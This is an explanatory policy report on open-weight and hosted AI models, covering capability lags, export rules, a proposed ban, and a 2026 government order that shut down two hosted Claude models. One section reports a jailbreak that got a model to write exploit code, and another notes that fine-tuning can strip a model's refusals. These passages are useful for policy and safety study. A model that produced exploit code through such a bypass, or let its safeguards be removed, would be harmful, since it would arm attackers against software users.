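When a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, its owner can monitor and restrict how people use it. Those controls matter less once an open-weight model has the same ability. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how much warning society gets.

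Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights were released.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
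|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models trail further in hacking. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. He found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

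In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, on three practice networks built for testing attacks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. The delay between closed and open models reaching the same level of hacking ability had therefore stayed roughly the same, while the abilities available to everyone had grown.

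Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model can complete a task that takes a person twelve hours, the best open one can complete a task that takes about seven.

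All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a private model may therefore have more than three months before an open model catches up, but outsiders benefit from the extra time only if the developer tells them what it found.

For hacking, even a three-month delay is useful, because defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model without restrictions. Amodei considers biology a much harder case. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best.

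### Attackers and open models

Open models can also shorten the time defenders have to install a fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. WannaCry's makers struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, so careful owners had time to install it, but in Lee's test even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

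In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view after "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that came to light that month. He describes it as the point when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on the people repairing those flaws may show that the system is working, since more people are now doing repairs.

### Export rules for published weights

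In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that required companies to get a licence before sending certain model weights abroad. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put their weights in a new category of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

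The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. This followed the general principle that US export law does not cover software that is already widely available, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Requiring a licence to export those models would have protected little, since foreigners could download something better.

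These exemptions meant that the rule would cover fewer models as open ones improved. If it applied today, and officials compared models as Raschka does, it would cover only closed models that beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly those from the last three months. Oddly, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but apparently not to post them for the whole world. In the 1990s, by contrast, posting an encryption program online counted as exporting it.

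The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Dropping it also removed a restriction on American cloud companies that rented computing power to Chinese AI developers, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the Commerce Department was still not enforcing the category in July 2026.

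China's government wants both openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so leading Chinese releases have continued.

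### The 2026 dispute over a ban

The White House had opposed a ban a year before the dispute. In August 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, which would in effect have barred American firms from using their models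 without a licence.

The industry's open letter appeared on 24 July. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the effort, and more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. The signers argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers can find weaknesses that one company would miss. They add that closed models can be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

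Google and OpenAI signed, leaving Anthropic the only leading American developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never called for one, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

Amodei gave two reasons why banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help with the dangers he worries about most. An authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, which the ban would not prevent. And anyone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable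 models, open or closed.

He did dispute the letter's claims about safety. He thought that giving everyone a capable model could help attackers more than defenders, and that testing should settle the question for each kind of danger. The evidence from hacking supports both sides. Defenders can use open models to search for flaws, but Lee's result shows that an attacker with the same model can exploit a fix before users receive it.

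Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run their own models, while developers of closed models would gain from restrictions on free competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that rules presented as safety measures could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI also sells closed models, so its signature is some evidence against a simple commercial explanation.

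Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that the letter's supporters went too far, because developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as developers of closed ones. According to Mozilla, US policymakers had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

### Why other countries want their own copies

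The owner of a hosted model, or the owner's government, can cut off a government or company that depends on it, but nobody can cut off a copy on the user's own servers. The loss of control that worries safety researchers is therefore a benefit to countries that have no leading AI developer. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the American security think tank CNAS, considers restrictions on open models from this angle, as a matter of countries' "AI sovereignty".

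Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, warns that if the United States shut down its own open models, the rest of the world would move to Chinese ones. Raschka's figures suggest that banning only Chinese models would leave Americans with less advanced open models. In early December the best American open model was 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one.

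However, a free copy does not make its holder fully independent. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy of giving away models and selling the services around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. If relations with China broke down, a country could keep using its copy, but it would lose future versions and might lose the cloud services and support that its systems relied on.

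### What a ban could reach

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which activity the government bans.

| What the law forbids | Who has to obey | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights without approval | Developers in that country | Developers abroad, models already public |
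| Hosting or business use of unapproved models | Cloud companies, providers that sell access, other firms | Private copies, providers abroad |
| Downloading or possessing a model | Everyone in that country | Copies that police never find |
| Dealing with a foreign developer | Banks and companies | Copies that others have already made |

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, argues that a state can bar companies from hosting or using unapproved models even if private copies remain. Earlier attempts at control support his argument. Meta's licence kept LLaMA out of most commercial products for a few months after the model leaked, although anyone could download it. Large companies have too much to lose to defy a ban openly.

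Amodei's objection that attackers are not legitimate businesses is strong against a ban on business use but weaker against a ban on hosting, because a criminal without a data centre has to buy access to a leading open model from a provider or rent chips to run it. If the law required providers to filter requests and watch for misuse, they could restore some of the safeguards that the developer gave up by publishing the model.

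An attacker could get around hosting rules by using a provider in a country without them, renting chips and loading the weights privately, or choosing a smaller model that runs at home. Smaller models also keep improving, so a task that needs a data centre this year may later run on a laptop. Hosting rules would therefore mostly delay attackers and deter casual ones, and would need to be combined with controls on chips to do more.

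Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues for regulating firms that provide access to models, and recommends abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims. A writer in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, and would do little about domestic misuse.

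Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". The likely chokepoints are the developer before release and, after release, the owners of the chips that the largest models need.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated encryption source code as speech, and in 2024 civil-liberties groups warned the government that export controls on weights might raise the same problem. Rozenshtein disagrees because weights are unreadable to people, who use them mainly to make a machine act.

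Rozenshtein considers two ways to save the argument. The first is that weights might count as scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which also means little to anyone who simply reads it. He answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, and seldom as a description of anything. The second is that users might have a right to run the model. The government could not ban a video game, for example, merely because nobody reads the ones and zeros in its program file. He accepts that such a right may exist, but notes that hundreds of millions of people use hosted models without needing the weights.

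That reply is strong when a law restricts only publication. It would be weaker if the government also barred companies from hosting the model, since users would then have no lawful way to run it. It also doesn't hold for researchers who study a model's internals and publish what they find, because they need the weights. A law could exempt them, but Meta's experience with LLaMA shows the risk of giving complete files to many approved researchers.

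Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal question unsettled but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to vague criteria, a deadline that officials could avoid and the lack of any appeal to a court. To address these objections, a licensing law for weights could name the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, set a firm deadline and let a judge review the decision.

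The length of the deadline would matter to developers. Officials in the 1990s had 90 days to decide on an encryption licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, so a 90-day wait would have more than doubled its lag. If closed models also had to wait for approval, open ones would fall less far behind.

### Testing and staged release

A developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them, so tests can affect the decision to publish only if they are done beforehand. The tests also have to measure what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request when it is published may still be dangerous if a few hours of fine-tuning can make it answer them.

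Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access for those that have proved safer. A developer could first offer a model only on its own servers, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights later if it found nothing serious. Hosting the model first also gives outsiders time to test it while the developer can still change or withdraw it.

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own services on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. AISI published its test results on 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out, which was too late for any finding to lead Moonshot to keep them private.

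Amodei wants compulsory testing of the most capable models in every country, with exemptions for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He admits that this would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Without such an agreement, American tests would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model that Americans could then download.

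### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in its weights, where fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If the material was removed before training, someone who wants the skill has to find that material and either train the model on it or supply it with each request.

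Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied a related method, training a model in modules. If a dangerous ability ended up mostly in one module, the developer could leave that module out of the published file. Amodei calls such work promising.

How well filtering works probably depends on what is being removed. Stability AI could remove adult images from its training data because they are easy to separate from other pictures. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A model that is good at finding and repairing faults in software will also be good at finding faults to exploit. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, which require some specialised knowledge that a general-purpose model can do without.

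## The June 2026 order against two hosted Claude models

A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can still switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic had to do this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

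| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign use, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

### The letter and the shutdown

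The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

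Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The shutdown took only hours because nobody outside Anthropic had the weights. Customers used the models through accounts, which stopped working when Anthropic stopped answering requests. The National Security Agency could not disable its stolen hacking tools this way.

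Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had sent the chipmaker Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific customers, and an order covering every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented.

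Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The second power is tied to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off users in Canada or France.

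Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law on emerging technologies requires (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

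### The jailbreak behind the order

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence as the reason for the order.

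Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models and that all of them could do it. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order addressed to Anthropic could not affect.

The company also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a leading model, because no developer knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair process.

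Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but the letter gave Anthropic no details of the evidence.

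Anthropic and the government were also already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decision was about the jailbreak.

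### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, only the question and the answer cross the border. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export, and cloud companies had relied on them since.

The government's best reply is that if a foreign company can use enough of a model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities, a process called distillation, then giving the company access is a little like giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules already cover a similar case. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but handing over the object code that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from the object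 code to the source code. BIS has also said that merely having potential access to technology is not enough to count as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might fit the rules' definition of technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

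The law applies most easily to the weights, since they are a file that somebody could send abroad. But a control on the weights alone would have changed nothing for ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

The government's other powers would not have been an easy substitute either. The Treasury already bans some cloud services for Russia under sanctions law, but that law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify.

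Congress had been considering the gap for months. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the AI policy institute IAPS, says that the House text appears broad enough to cover hosted models too, whereas the Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS did not yet have this power. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule on China's remote access to advanced computing that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, but that rule does not settle the question for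 models.

No court has settled it either. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the model was available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is partly advocacy.

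### What changed before the withdrawal

The government first restored Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off. Almost anyone could sign up for it, whereas the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

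Anthropic meanwhile improved a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The new version blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably innocent, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter is likely to reach only this safety margin, not the most dangerous abilities. The company says nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous tasks.

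Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials early access to future models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. The judges in *Bernstein* had found similar faults in the licensing of encryption programs.

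The order also affected companies that had received no letter. On 2 June President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and had ruled out compulsory licensing. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they stayed out of the scheme. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had by then restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not ideal.

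### The case for structured access

Four years before the order, Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford argued in *Structured access* for keeping powerful models on their developers' servers. He starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy its weights, study them and pass them on, and they can also use the model to write essays or find faults in programs. A company that hosts the model can let people use it without giving them the weights.

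Shevlane thinks developers cannot get the same result by publishing only part of a model, because people either know too little to use a dangerous technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had full use of the model.

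He divides the controls on a hosted model into two kinds. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Developers can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests, or into the access procedure, such as by vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls or building their own version without them. Hosting provides most of this second kind, because customers have no copy to alter.

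Anthropic offered the same model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one for the public with strict filters and one for vetted defenders with fewer. When Amazon researchers found a gap in the filters, Anthropic could close it for every user at once because it hosted the model, which Meta could not have done for LLaMA.

Shevlane says structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because governments or other bodies could make decisions about access. In June 2026 a government did so, acting under export rules written for other purposes and giving the company less than two hours.

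### What users pay for this control

Users of a hosted model depend on both the company that runs it and that company's government. Legion and other customers had no warning of the shutdown and no say in how it ended. Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover sudden government shutdowns in their contracts and to have a replacement model ready. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

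The owner of a hosted model can also change it without switching it off, whereas a person running an open-weight model can be sure it will stay the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it passed some requests for help with building advanced AI to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers complained, and within days the company agreed to make the switch visible, according to Fortune (2026). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was holding back other developers while remaining free to use the model for the same work.

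Monitoring somewhat reduces users' privacy. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this caused problems with customers. More precise control would require even more information. Anthropic responded to Lutnick's order by shutting everyone out, partly because it knew so little about its users. To obey the order without cutting off Americans, it would have had to know every user's nationality, which for a service with hundreds of millions of users means collecting a huge number of identity documents.

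### Keeping the weights from thieves

All of this control depends on the weights staying on the company's servers. Lutnick's letter would not have affected a thief with a copy.

In its 2024 study of how to secure weights, RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
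| 3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The higher levels require much more than good passwords. RAND recommended keeping weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access and preparing for threats from staff. These measures are hard to combine with running a popular service. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own products, and every extra place that holds the weights must also be defended.

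Research that Bengio and colleagues cited in early 2026 suggests that AI data centres fall short of level 5 security. The lack of any confirmed model theft is only mildly reassuring, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A rival with ordinary customer accounts can get some of a model's abilities by distillation, without breaking into anything. The rival can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work during training.

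In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives the figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

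That is an average of about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic would therefore have had trouble spotting the campaign from any one account and had to look for patterns across many. OpenAI and Google have reported similar efforts.

Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk testified in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models.

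It is unclear how much the accused companies gained. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges but makes some of China's most powerful models, so distillation may matter less than people assume. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and a company may learn more from a few well-chosen answers than from millions of routine ones.

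Developers can look for requests that seem designed to produce training data, refuse to answer them and close the accounts that send them. They can also try to spoil the data, as Anthropic did with the fake tool descriptions in Claude Code. Sokhansanj wants companies to share what they learn about fraudulent accounts, because the people behind an account that Anthropic closes may also have one at OpenAI. Competition law makes companies wary of sharing this information, so he suggests a legal exemption.

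### Why trade-secret law fits badly

Trade secret law does not cover distillation well, though American politicians often call it theft. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A developer keeps its weights secret, so stealing them would probably break this law. But the developer sells the model's answers to anyone with an account, and a company that distills the model usually collects only those answers.

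The best counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any ordinary customer. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a company had copied a huge number of insurance quotes from a rival's public website. But that case also involved copied program code, and copying the quotes partly reproduced the private database behind them, whereas a model's answers do not reveal its weights. Sokhansanj thinks the argument would be stronger if a rival obtained hidden material, such as a model's full private reasoning, but he sees no evidence of that.

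Copyright does not help the developer much either, because purely AI-generated text has no human author. Distillation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which gives the developer a contract claim but does not make distillation theft.

Sokhansanj considers computer-fraud law more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not violate that law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. The ruling may not cover someone who uses a false identity to regain access after the company has closed their account. An appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public website to get at protected records. The offence in such a case is gaining access by deception, so the law would not give AI companies ownership of their models' answers.

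These laws are hard to enforce against a company in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill that would allow sanctions on foreign companies involved in distillation, but Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better at punishing distillation than at stopping it.

### Shared and resold accounts

False accounts matter even if nobody is training a rival model, because every rule about who may use a hosted model relies on the company knowing who its users are. Sokhansanj describes networks of intermediaries that disguise the real user. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported are the clearest documented case. They show that a company can lose track of its customers on a large scale, but they are little help in estimating how many people buy access from unauthorised sellers for other purposes, such as hacking.

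Much resale of access to Claude is lawful. Tech Policy Press notes that cloud companies sell access and other firms build products on the model. Anthropic may then know which firm is paying but not who is using the model. Legion was an American company with staff in Canada, so checking the account holder's nationality would not have been enough to comply with Lutnick's order.

If Anthropic had been able to block only users registered as foreign, it would have cut off honest customers in Canada and France but missed anyone using a false American identity. Switching the models off for everyone stopped those users too.

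## Controlling the chips that a copy needs

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 because the model ran only on servers the company controlled. Nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's disk, but the copy does nothing until a computer loads it, and the largest models need expensive chips. A government could therefore control the chips instead of the files. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The owners of large AI data centres are also much easier to find than the owners of home 3D printers, which some states want to block from making guns.

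### How much hardware a copy needs

A model writes its answer one token (a word fragment) at a time, and the computer has to read the weights again for each token. If a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in four bits (half a byte), its weights take up 500 gigabytes. Many accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations, have 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least seven of them. It also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so a user would probably use a standard server with eight.

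Speed is the main reason for using accelerators. Nvidia's H100 can read about three terabytes a second from its memory, so seven of them can read all the weights in about a fortieth of a second. A disk that reads five gigabytes a second would take 100 seconds to read them for each token, so a 750-word answer would take more than a day.

Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a twentieth, it would read 25 gigabytes per token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 250 gigabytes a second, could then produce about ten tokens a second without any accelerators. Controls on AI chips would therefore slow down someone with one copy, but might not stop them if they were willing to wait.

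Small models don't need a server. A model with eight billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up four gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

Running many copies or training a new model takes far more hardware. The training estimate below is for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which the Biden administration's abandoned export rule would have applied. It assumes that each H100 achieves 40% of its top speed.

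| Task | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| Running an eight-billion-parameter model | None |
| Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 7, or 8 in a standard server |
| Running 1,000 separate copies of it | 8,000 |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days | About 32,000 |

A single server can answer several users at once, so the world's chips could support more AI agents than there are servers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models.

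These differences affect which dangers chip controls can reduce. Someone who wants advice on making a biological weapon may need only one copy. An attacker who wants to break into thousands of networks at once needs many, and a developer who wants a better model needs a large data centre for months.

### The American chip rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to limit Chinese companies' ability to build and run leading models. It has since allowed some sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously refused such applications by default. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what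 the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also check who uses the chips remotely.

Until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS's old opinions on remote use covered rented computing power as well as software. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

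The November rule regulates the chips in those data centres. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

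"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840, and roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit.

That many chips would take more than ten years to complete the training run in the table, though they could run about 95 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The rule therefore restricts large training projects and mass use, but a Chinese company can still rent a few servers abroad to run any open-weight model.

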